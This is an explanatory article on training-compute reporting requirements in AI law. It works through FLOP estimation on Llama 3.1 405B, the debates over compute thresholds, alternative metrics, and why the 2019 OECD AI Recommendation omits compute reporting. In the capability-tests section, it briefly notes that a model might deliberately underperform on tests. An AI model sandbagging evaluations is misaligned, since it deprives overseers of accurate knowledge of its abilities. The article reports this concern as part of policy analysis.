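# Compute reporting requirements in AI governance and their absence from early international principles

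## What training compute is and what a reporting duty asks for

A compute reporting requirement is a legal duty to give a public authority information about the computing that a company uses or owns for training artificial intelligence (AI) models. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies in the United States to notify the federal government of very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires developers to notify the European Commission when the computing used to train a model passes a set amount. The earlier Recommendation on AI, adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, contains no such duty.

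Regulators chose training compute largely because it rises with what models can do and because developers can estimate it in advance. What a company reports under a rule depends on exactly what counts as training compute and on how much two honest calculations of it can differ.

### An amount and a speed

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters a little each time, which takes multiplications and additions. Most of these are floating-point operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers with a movable decimal point, so the usual unit is the FLOP, which is one such operation.

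FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips can work, while FLOP measures the amount of compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) converts speed into an amount of compute for a single NVIDIA A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, the chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

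The abbreviations for amounts and rates of computation are easy to confuse. Meta writes "FLOPs" for an amount, while chip makers write "TFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second. Some research papers measure amounts in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the work of a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The difference between amount and rate matters in law because a limit in FLOP applies to a model, while a limit in FLOP/s applies to a machine.

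### Two ways to estimate it

The first method works from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. As each token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts these as two operations, following the convention chip makers use when they state peak speeds. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. This involves two calculations, each requiring about as much computation as the forward pass, so *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, multiplies the forward count by three, for a total of six operations per parameter per token.

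The GPT-3 paper leaves attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, out of the formula because attention typically took less than 10% of the total compute in the models it covered. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that uses the same formula to compare open models, counts only their active parameters. Using the full parameter count would overstate such a model's training compute, sometimes several times over.

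The second method works from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × share of peak achieved

The last factor is needed because chips never sustain their advertised peak speed, since they have to wait for data from memory and from one another. When the true share of peak speed isn't public, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues suggest assuming 30% for large language models. The peak also depends on how precisely the chip does its arithmetic. NVIDIA lists a peak for its H100 chip of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,979 trillion in the less precise 8-bit format, so assuming the wrong format changes the estimate by a factor of two.

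### The two methods on Llama 3.1 405B

Few developers of the largest models publish the inputs to either formula. Meta did so for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024, and the model is useful here for that reason alone. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, it has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. It is a dense model, which means that every parameter is active for every token. The first formula gives

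6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

the same figure that the Llama Team states.

For the second formula, the model card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all three sizes of the model, lists 30.84 million GPU (chip) hours for the 405B version and 39.3 million for all three together. Meta trained the 405B version on up to about 16,000 H100 GPUs, which reached between 38% and 43% of their peak BF16 speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s each. Multiplying the 30.84 million hours by 3,600 seconds and by the peak speed gives 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and 40% of that is 4.4 × 10^25.

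| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| GPU hours at 40% of peak | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| GPU hours at 40% of peak, less 10% for lost time | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| GPU hours at an assumed 30% of peak | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| GPU hours at full peak speed | 1.1 × 10^26 |

The hardware estimate is about 16% higher than the design estimate, and lost time probably explains most of the difference. The Llama Team counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch of training and reported that useful training time was over 90% of elapsed time. The model card does not specify whether its hours include the stoppages. If they do, subtracting a full 10% lowers the hardware estimate to 4.0 × 10^25.

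Attention is another likely cause. NVIDIA's benchmarking guide for the same model lists 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for one sequence of 8,192 tokens. The short formula gives 1.99 × 10^16, about 8% less. If Meta counted attention when it measured its share of peak, the hardware estimate includes computation that the formula omits.

A third possible explanation, recalculation, does not fit well. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later, which adds operations without improving the model. But Meta did not need this technique when training on sequences of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the run. The remaining gap is no larger than the uncertainty in the 38% to 43% range, and the full 16% would fall within the 30% margin of error that the European Commission accepts, according to PPC Land.

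For the law, it matters more which side of a limit the model falls on. Both methods put Llama 3.1 405B well above the EU's limit of 10^25 FLOP and well below the limit of 10^26 in the revoked US order. To reach the US limit with the same model, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. The last row of the table is the exception. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the hardware method in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute as chip-days times peak operations, without a discount for the share achieved. Taken literally, that puts Llama over 10^26. The Forum calls the design formula more precise and treats the hardware method as suitable for a first assessment, where an overestimate does little harm. In a statutory filing, an overestimate could put a company under duties that it does not owe.

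Neither formula specifies which computation to count, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* finds no agreed standard. The figure customarily covers only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data, and leaves out test runs and later refinement. Heim and Koessler defend this custom. They estimate that fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a trained model on narrower data, usually takes about 1% of pre-training compute, and at most about 14% in the large cases they know of. The AI Act counts compute cumulatively and includes fine-tuning.

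The Frontier Model Forum would leave abandoned versions of a model out of the compute count, since nothing from them enters the final product. Epoch AI points to a harder case, distillation, in which a small model learns by imitating a larger one. The small model's own training run may use little compute, but its abilities depend partly on the compute used to train the larger one.

### Five kinds of rule

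Laws that mention training compute use it in different ways, and some require developers to report training runs. According to Heim and Koessler, the 2023 US order required companies to notify the government of ongoing or planned work on models above 10^26 operations. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

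Only the developer knows both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, and it knows them early. Meta first set a compute budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, then used small experimental runs to derive the model's size from it. The runs pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta chose 405 billion parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, therefore proposes that developers give notice when they commit resources to pre-training. The final compute figure is known only when training stops, because a run can end early or go on longer than planned.

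A second design requires the owner of a computing cluster to report the cluster's capacity. The US order included this duty as well. Capacity is measured in FLOP/s, and the owner knows it as soon as it has chosen the chips, before any training starts. Regulators can use the figure to estimate how quickly a large model could appear, but it gives them no information about a particular model, because the owner may use the machines to train one large model or many small ones, or to run finished models for customers. A cluster of 16,384 H100s has a peak of about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At 40% of that speed, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in 18 days and 10^26 in roughly six months. A training run may also use only part of a cluster. Meta's cluster held 24,000 GPUs, of which the Llama run used up to 16,000.

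Many developers rent their chips, so the cloud company can also report. It knows the type of chip and the hours billed, and it can keep a running total during the rental. It normally does not know the number of parameters or tokens, or the share of peak speed that the customer achieves. If Meta had rented its 30.84 million GPU hours, the cloud company could have calculated the ceiling of 1.1 × 10^26 operations but would have had to guess the actual amount. The hours alone also don't show whether the customer was training a model or running one, and if a customer splits the work between two providers, each sees only its own share. Heim and Koessler still count it as an advantage of compute that such outsiders can confirm usage without learning a developer's trade secrets.

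Under a documentation duty, the developer records the figure and hands it over later, either at a fixed point or when the authority asks. WilmerHale notes that developers under the EU guidelines must keep records of how they estimated their compute, whether from hardware or from the model's architecture. The developer has the final figure when training ends, but the authority may see it only months later, or never if it does not ask. However, the authority can get the method along with the figure, which matters because estimates for Llama ranged from 3.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 depending on the method alone.

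The remaining kind uses compute only as a threshold. A developer that crosses it takes on other duties, such as publishing a safety policy or reporting accidents, but does not have to disclose a compute figure. The developer must still calculate its compute, before or during training, to find out whether the law applies. The authority learns at most that the company considers itself covered. US state laws that define a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for many uses) that took more than 10^26 operations to train are of this kind. On a strict definition, such laws contain no compute reporting requirement, although people often mention them alongside laws that have one.

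One statute can combine several of these. The AI Act requires providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to submit a notification, evaluate the models, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

### Binding law and international recommendations

All five designs depend on a legal instrument that can require a company to act. Under a binding law, a regulator or court can penalize a company that fails to comply, commonly with a fine. The AI Act, an EU regulation, applies to companies directly. An executive order binds US government agencies, which then use whatever powers Congress has given them over companies, and a president can revoke it at any time.

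Binding laws are often supplemented by texts that have no legal force. The AI Act treats compute as relevant, but the European Commission (2025) set out the method for counting it in an annex to its guidelines. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) describes those guidelines as non-binding and adds that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A developer that ignores them runs a real risk, because they are backed by a binding statute and an authority with the power to enforce it.

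An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment, not backed by such a statute. The OECD's Council adopts it, and the governments that commit to following it are called adherents, whether or not they are OECD members. It places no duty on companies, and no court can enforce it against a government. An adherent that wants to make it legally binding has to pass its own law.

The 2019 Recommendation was not binding, so it could not have imposed a compute reporting requirement. It could have recommended that governments enact one, or that developers disclose their training compute voluntarily. Its non-binding form does not explain why it recommended neither.

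## Why regulators use training compute, and the objections

Governments ask companies to report training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because they want to identify AI models that could be dangerous. The usual argument is that more compute makes a model better at the task it trains on, and that a model that is better at that task can do more things, so it can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails. Compute is also a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and using a lot of it takes machinery that is hard to hide. Critics have disputed every step of the argument linking compute to harm, and some of their objections have grown stronger since the EU and the United States wrote their thresholds.

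### From compute to capability, and from capability to harm

A language model trains by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss is a number for how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

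With that exponent, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%, provided the developer divides the compute well between a bigger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase for a bigger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens and took nearly the same compute. According to Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the correction changed the shape of the curves, but scale still brings strong returns. It also meant that two developers could use the same number of FLOP and end up with models of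 different quality.

The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from companies spending more.

Regulators want to know whether a model can, for example, help someone break into a power company's network. A developer can use scaling laws to forecast the next-token prediction loss of a model at 10^26 FLOP, but it can forecast the model's practical abilities far less well. Heim and Koessler report that improvements in loss tend to go with improvements on practical tasks, with exceptions. Larger models did worse on some tasks, although still larger models recovered on some of these. Other abilities seemed to appear suddenly, partly because of how they were scored. A test that accepts only the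 exact answer gives no credit for getting closer, so steady improvement looks like a jump. Other researchers reply that exact answers are what matter in real use.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that no policy has explained why its limit is 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number. Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab of the AI company Cohere, bases much of her case on this gap. Heim and Koessler describe 10^25 to 10^26 as the range of the most advanced models in mid-2024 and say that unprecedented abilities might appear above it, but they don't derive either limit. On that reading, the limits reflect the compute used by the most advanced models when officials wrote the rules, and nobody has tied either number to a known danger. Legislators were still arguing over the two numbers in 2026.

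The last step, from capability to harm, depends on much besides the model. Heim and Koessler list whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to misuse it and how able they are, and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures. Hooker gives a simpler example, in which two models are trained with the same number of FLOP but pose different risks because only one then had safety training. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "only a very crude proxy" for risk, because the correlations between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk are all imperfect.

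### What a regulator can see and count

Training compute is a crude proxy, but it can still be the best one available to regulators. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other inputs to an AI model. Once someone has published a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Skill is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may track researchers. Chips, however, are physical objects that a government can count. Computing capacity that one customer is using is not available to another, and a chip's owner can cut a customer off.

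Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage, networking and cooling, and the buildings for such clusters need permits and power lines and sometimes cost billions of dollars. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines from ASML, the only company that makes equipment for printing the finest circuits.

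The physical properties of chips are a good argument for a rule about clusters, and for believing that someone could check a reported figure. They are less useful for a rule about models, because they don't reveal what the chips are doing. A satellite picture can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI. Sastry and colleagues point out that a government would need the owner to monitor and report how customers use the computers, which raises privacy concerns. For a rule about models, compute is useful because it can be expressed as one number in one unit.

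Regulators police how people use most products once they are finished. Sastry and colleagues argue that doing the same with AI models would come too late for the gravest risks. Running one copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips, too few to detect reliably, and copies can spread widely through theft or downloads. A model could also cause harm inside the company that built it, before any release. Sastry and colleagues compare controlling compute to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers precursor chemicals as well as weapons. The comparison is limited because nearly all large-scale computing is harmless.

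Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a compute threshold keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and for a 10^26 run about $70 million. They assume that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. At the 40% of peak speed that Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, a 10^25 FLOP run takes about 7 million GPU hours, which would cost about $13 million at the same rent. Most university labs could not afford either amount. As computing gets cheaper, however, a fixed threshold will exclude fewer small developers.

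### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that a compute threshold should only identify the few models that deserve a closer look, and that what the developer has to do should depend on that closer look. In their view, duties that follow directly from exceeding the threshold should be cheap or reversible, such as notifying an authority, testing the model and taking precautions that the developer may later drop. Costly and lasting duties should depend on the test results. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same position and adds that a threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

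Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide what needs closer scrutiny. In an ecological risk assessment, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration, and only then studies the site in depth. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks, even though a platform of that size may be harmless.

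Treating the compute threshold as a filter changes how much weight each objection deserves. Missing a dangerous model is much worse than flagging a harmless one, because the dangerous model may reach the public before any authority has heard of it, while the harmless one only requires some paperwork and testing from its developer. Hooker objects that regulators equate compute with a propensity for harm. Heim and Koessler do not hold that position, and they fault her for the objection. Her objection that the chosen number lacks justification still applies, because a filter also needs a specific number.

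The 2023 US order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold, but Hooker sees no sign that such models carry a decidedly different risk from earlier ones. Developers could also avoid this threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, so that the general threshold applied instead. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure about compute thresholds in biology, where researchers have not established scaling laws well and data quality matters more. Among general models, a uniform threshold falls harder on developers who try to serve many languages, because each additional language tends to take more compute.

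Regulators do not need a compute threshold to address many AI harms. Discrimination in hiring depends on where an employer uses a model, and copyright and privacy problems arise with models of any size. Heim and Koessler say that most AI rules should not depend on compute.

### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker's best-known evidence is that some small models outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM with only 4.5% of BLOOM's 176 billion parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, the best score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Hooker attributes the gains to cleaner data, better training methods and techniques applied after pre-training, most of which add little to the compute count.

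However, these comparisons count parameters and leave out training tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model has less than a twentieth of the parameters of a 180-billion-parameter model, but if it is trained on five times as many tokens, it uses more than a fifth of the compute. The comparisons therefore understate how much compute the smaller models needed to outperform larger ones.

They also leave the top of the range untested. Some big models perform poorly, which shows that a compute threshold will sometimes catch a model that does not matter. Missing a model that does matter is the more serious mistake, and to show that a threshold would do this, a critic would need a small model that matches the best in the world. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a newsletter article written when GPT-4 was current, replies that smaller models sometimes win, but the frontier language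 models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute. That was a fair description of the field at the time. The rising scores of small models better support an argument about what happens later, when abilities that first appeared at the frontier become available in models far below the threshold.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, another newsletter article, objects that thresholds give developers one more reason to economize on compute, because doing so lets them avoid scrutiny. Heim and Koessler answer that with a given method, less compute means a weaker model, so a developer who shrinks a training run to avoid the rule also gives up some of the capability that justified the rule. Developers already have a strong reason to economize, since the largest runs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. The extra incentive probably matters only to a company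 whose training run would otherwise be just over the threshold.

### The falling price of a capability

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months).

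Because of that spread, officials cannot tell from this evidence how soon a legal compute threshold will become outdated. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. At the fast end of the range, the same drop takes about 17 months, and at the slow end, nearly four years.

It is also unclear whether regulators should raise or lower the limit over time. To keep covering models of the same capability, they have to lower it as training methods improve. But the same improvements, along with cheaper chips, allow more companies, including smaller ones, to reach any fixed limit, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper bound on how quickly a regulator might need to lower the limit. The limit can stay the same or rise if society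 learns to cope with a certain capability, or if tests show that models above the limit are harmless.

Hooker would replace the fixed number with a percentile of the models released each year, so that the limit adjusts automatically, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay, also recommends dynamic thresholds, along with clearer rules for counting FLOP. A moving limit keeps the number of covered models manageable, but if the training compute of frontier models rises tenfold, a model that was worth examining last year may no longer be covered, even though it is no safer.

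### Compute that the count leaves out

In a 2025 article written with staff of Google DeepMind, Epoch AI observes that algorithmic progress by itself would only require periodic updates. It thinks the harder problem is that developers have changed where they spend compute. When officials drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of the total. Since then, developers have added reasoning training, in which a model learns by practice to work through problems at length before answering.

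Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 at its high-effort setting. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the most difficult level of the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI thinks that o1's additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

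The comparison is persuasive about the direction of the effect but less so about its size. Epoch AI acknowledges that it does not know for certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, or how much compute o1 took. The gain also combines the effects of additional training and the longer time o1 gets to work on each question. The figures are firmer for R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reasoning training, which used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

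This weakens Heim and Koessler's case for counting only pre-training. A fifth is far more than the 1% typical of fine-tuning, and it produced most of R1-Zero's mathematical ability. The AI Act's cumulative count is better here because it includes reasoning training, though it still treats an operation used for that training as equal to any other.

Reasoning training may also grow large enough for compute thresholds to capture. Epoch AI found that it had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training grew four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training started at 10% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training within three to five months, and a law that counts all training would then register it. Growth would have to slow soon afterwards, because reasoning training would face the same chip shortage as everything else. Thresholds therefore miss the most while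 reasoning training is small but very productive. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025. If that is right, ranking the two models by compute would put them in the wrong order. A compute threshold can still work as a filter in such cases, as long as both models exceed it.

Distillation is a more lasting problem. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. Most rules would count only that 3%, not the compute used to train BERT. More recently, Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. The same problem arises when one model writes text for another to train on. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about 25% of that used in pre-training. The AI Act counts this compute, but the 2023 US order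 did not. Epoch AI also notes that neither counts the compute used for reward models, which are separate models that grade answers during reasoning training.

A partial answer is that a strong student model needs a strong teacher model, and the teacher will usually have crossed the threshold. The regulator then knows of at least one company that can produce capable small models. This helps little if a foreign company owns the teacher, or if its developer has published it for anyone to download.

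Measures of training compute exclude the compute a model uses when it runs. A model can write many answers and pick the best, or reason for longer, without changing the developer's training figure. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) warns that this extra compute could make a model trained below the threshold as powerful as models above it. He sees practical limits, because returns level off and getting past these plateaus takes considerable research. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute, for example, might be unable to use most of it. But he doubts that a revised threshold could include compute at the time of use, because the total would depend on how each customer uses the model. He considers adding a second, lower training threshold alongside the one at 10^26.

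Search tools and programming environments have a similar effect. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's o3, which did much better on tests with tools than without them, with no additional training. In 2024, Heim and Koessler cited research that puts improvements after pre-training at the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute, and suggested that regulators set the threshold about a factor of ten lower to allow for future improvements. They also expected these techniques to improve large models at least as much as small ones, so larger models would mostly remain more capable. But a factor of ten would not cover the upper part of that range, and the o1 comparison makes their expectation less certain for models of the same generation.

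These objections apply less to rules about clusters than to rules about models, because a cluster's capacity in FLOP/s is the same whether the owner uses it for training, distillation or answering customers' questions. An authority that collects capacity figures therefore still has some information about the compute available for running models.

### How many models will cross the line

A training compute threshold is a useful filter only if most models fall below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the two common thresholds. Kumar and Manning projected the total compute developers would use for training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns.

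| Limit | Models past it in April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The median forecast implies that the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP doubles about every 18 months and the number above 10^26 about every eight months, with more new models added each year than the year before. The forecast starts with very few models above 10^26, so small errors in early growth greatly change the later count at that threshold. Past counts give the forecast some support. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model on the EU market whose developer had officially reported passing 10^25, a few more that outsiders estimated had passed it, and none officially reported above 10^26.

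Kumar and Manning warn that such numbers could strain the authorities and burden a growing list of developers. How serious this is depends on the duty, since an office can handle 165 notifications over several years but may not be able to examine 165 models in depth. Kumar and Manning also tested a moving limit that catches any model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, and found that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would suit a small office, but, as already mentioned, models would drop out of coverage without having become safer.

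All these counts include models whose developers never published a figure. Epoch AI calls the training compute it plots for o3 speculative, and it had to guess even which model o1 came from. Outsiders can estimate the compute of a traditional pre-training run when the developer reveals the inputs. They often lack those inputs for distillation and reasoning training, so the methods that make compute a worse guide to capability also make the developer's own figure harder to replace. However, Sastry and colleagues warn that commercially valuable compute data held by governments may attract spies.

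### Capability tests, risk estimates and company size

Because compute is a rough guide, a regulator might instead measure something closer to harm. Heim and Koessler rated the candidate measures against the features a filter needs, though the ratings are their own first-pass judgments.

| Metric | Link to risk | Ease of measuring | Difficulty of evading | Available before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
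| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

Capability tests directly measure what a model can do, through standard question sets or through experts who try to draw out dangerous behaviour. They are a natural second stage after a compute filter but a poor replacement for it. A tester who fails to find an ability has not shown that the model lacks it, since a slightly different prompt may bring it out. A company can choose tests that make its model look safe or train the model to score poorly, and some researchers worry that a model might underperform deliberately. The main limitation is that testing requires an existing model, so the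 results come too late to decide how well to guard the training run against theft.

Effective compute is meant to adjust the FLOP count for better methods. It is the amount of compute an older method would have needed to reach the same performance, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP by a method four times as efficient would count as 4 × 10^25. This would answer the objection from algorithmic progress if researchers agreed on which performance to compare, but they do not. Verifying the figure could also expose a company's technical advances. Heim and Koessler think effective compute suits companies' internal use but advise regulators against using it for now.

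Estimating risk directly would be best in theory. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that prevent safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes equivalents for AI, such as a cap on how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. But risk is harder to estimate for a new general-purpose technology than for aircraft, because it lacks a long accident record and can go wrong in countless ways. A company that must stay under a cap also has a reason to produce low estimates. The paper therefore recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then rely mainly on capability tests. It too treats compute as an initial filter.

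The remaining option is to regulate companies by their size or spending, which Epoch AI suggests as a way to avoid defining compute. A company's research budget includes the teacher model, the reward models and the failed experiments, so the company could not escape the rules by shifting compute from one stage to another. The budget also exists before training starts. But an authority can't tell from a spending figure which model to look at. A spending threshold would also cover rich companies that build nothing dangerous and miss small ones that distil a powerful model cheaply.

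California's legislature combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the final text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute cost over $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, so a model just over the compute threshold would have been exempt. If the hardware rented for the same price but ran at 40% of its peak speed, as Meta's did, training the model would have cost about $126 million and the bill would have applied.

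## The OECD Recommendation of 2019 and why it has no compute reporting

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard that governments adopted together, and it does not mention computing power. The OECD's background note gives no reason for the omission. Any explanation is therefore an inference from the wording, the people who helped draft it, and what they could have read about training compute at the time.

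### Drafting the text

Work on the Recommendation began in the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, where member governments deal with digital matters. In May 2018, the committee agreed to form a group of experts to scope principles that would "foster trust in and adoption of AI". It already planned to turn the result into a draft Recommendation during 2019. The experts advised the committee, which wrote the text. The OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), a guide for its network of AI experts, calls the 2018 group informal and describes its job as preparing a scoping proposal.

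The group first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an account by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD. It met again in Paris in November, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February during the World Government Summit. The committee then drafted the Recommendation from the group's final document, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March, less than six months after the experts first met. The OECD Council adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May 2019. In the slides *AI at the OECD*, OECD official Wyckoff (2019) counts 42 countries that signed up: the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

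The OECD's list of participants names 55 members of the expert group. Thirty-three are listed under a government or the European Commission, including the chair, Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the committee. Nine came from the bodies that advise the OECD on behalf of business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community, and the business members included employees of IBM and Microsoft. The other 13 were invited experts, including Jack Clark, then policy director of the AI laboratory OpenAI, and Verity Harding, co-lead of the ethics unit at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

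OpenAI had published an analysis of the growth of training compute in May 2018, four months before the group first met, and the largest training run in that analysis was DeepMind's. The group therefore had members who could have explained the subject to the others. The list gives names and employers but not what members said, so it doesn't show whether Clark, Harding or anyone else brought up compute, let alone proposed that companies report it.

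*Scoping the OECD AI principles*, the OECD's later account of the group's deliberations, highlights two products in its abstract: a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its lifecycle. Each topic had a subgroup, whose moderators appear in the list of participants. The Recommendation includes the framework, whose first phase, "design, data and models", covers planning, collecting data and building the model. A training run is part of building the model, a step the definition does not divide further.

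Some members made specific demands. TUAC's priorities included a right to an explanation, audits of machine learning for bias and security risks, and obligatory simulation and validation when companies test AI. The Recommendation asks for explanations but does not urge governments to make testing obligatory. Although the unions asked for duties that the final text leaves out, none of their published priorities concerned computing power. The closest was a call for more public research, because public laboratories lacked the resources of corporate ones.

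### Provisions that could have covered compute

The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments. Many principles address "AI actors", meaning organizations and individuals who play an active role in the lifecycle of an AI system. The term covers both developers and companies that only use a system. Five provisions deal with information or technical resources.

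| Provision | Who should act | Who receives the information or resource |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3, transparency | AI actors | The public, users and people whom an outcome affects |
| 1.4(b), traceability | AI actors | Anyone who analyses an outcome or makes an inquiry |
| 2.2, digital ecosystem | Governments | People and companies that need data, technology or infrastructure |
| 2.5(b), sharing AI knowledge | Governments | Other governments and stakeholders |
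| 2.5(d), metrics | Governments | Governments that compare countries or track progress |

None of these provisions asks a developer to send information about its training runs to a public authority.

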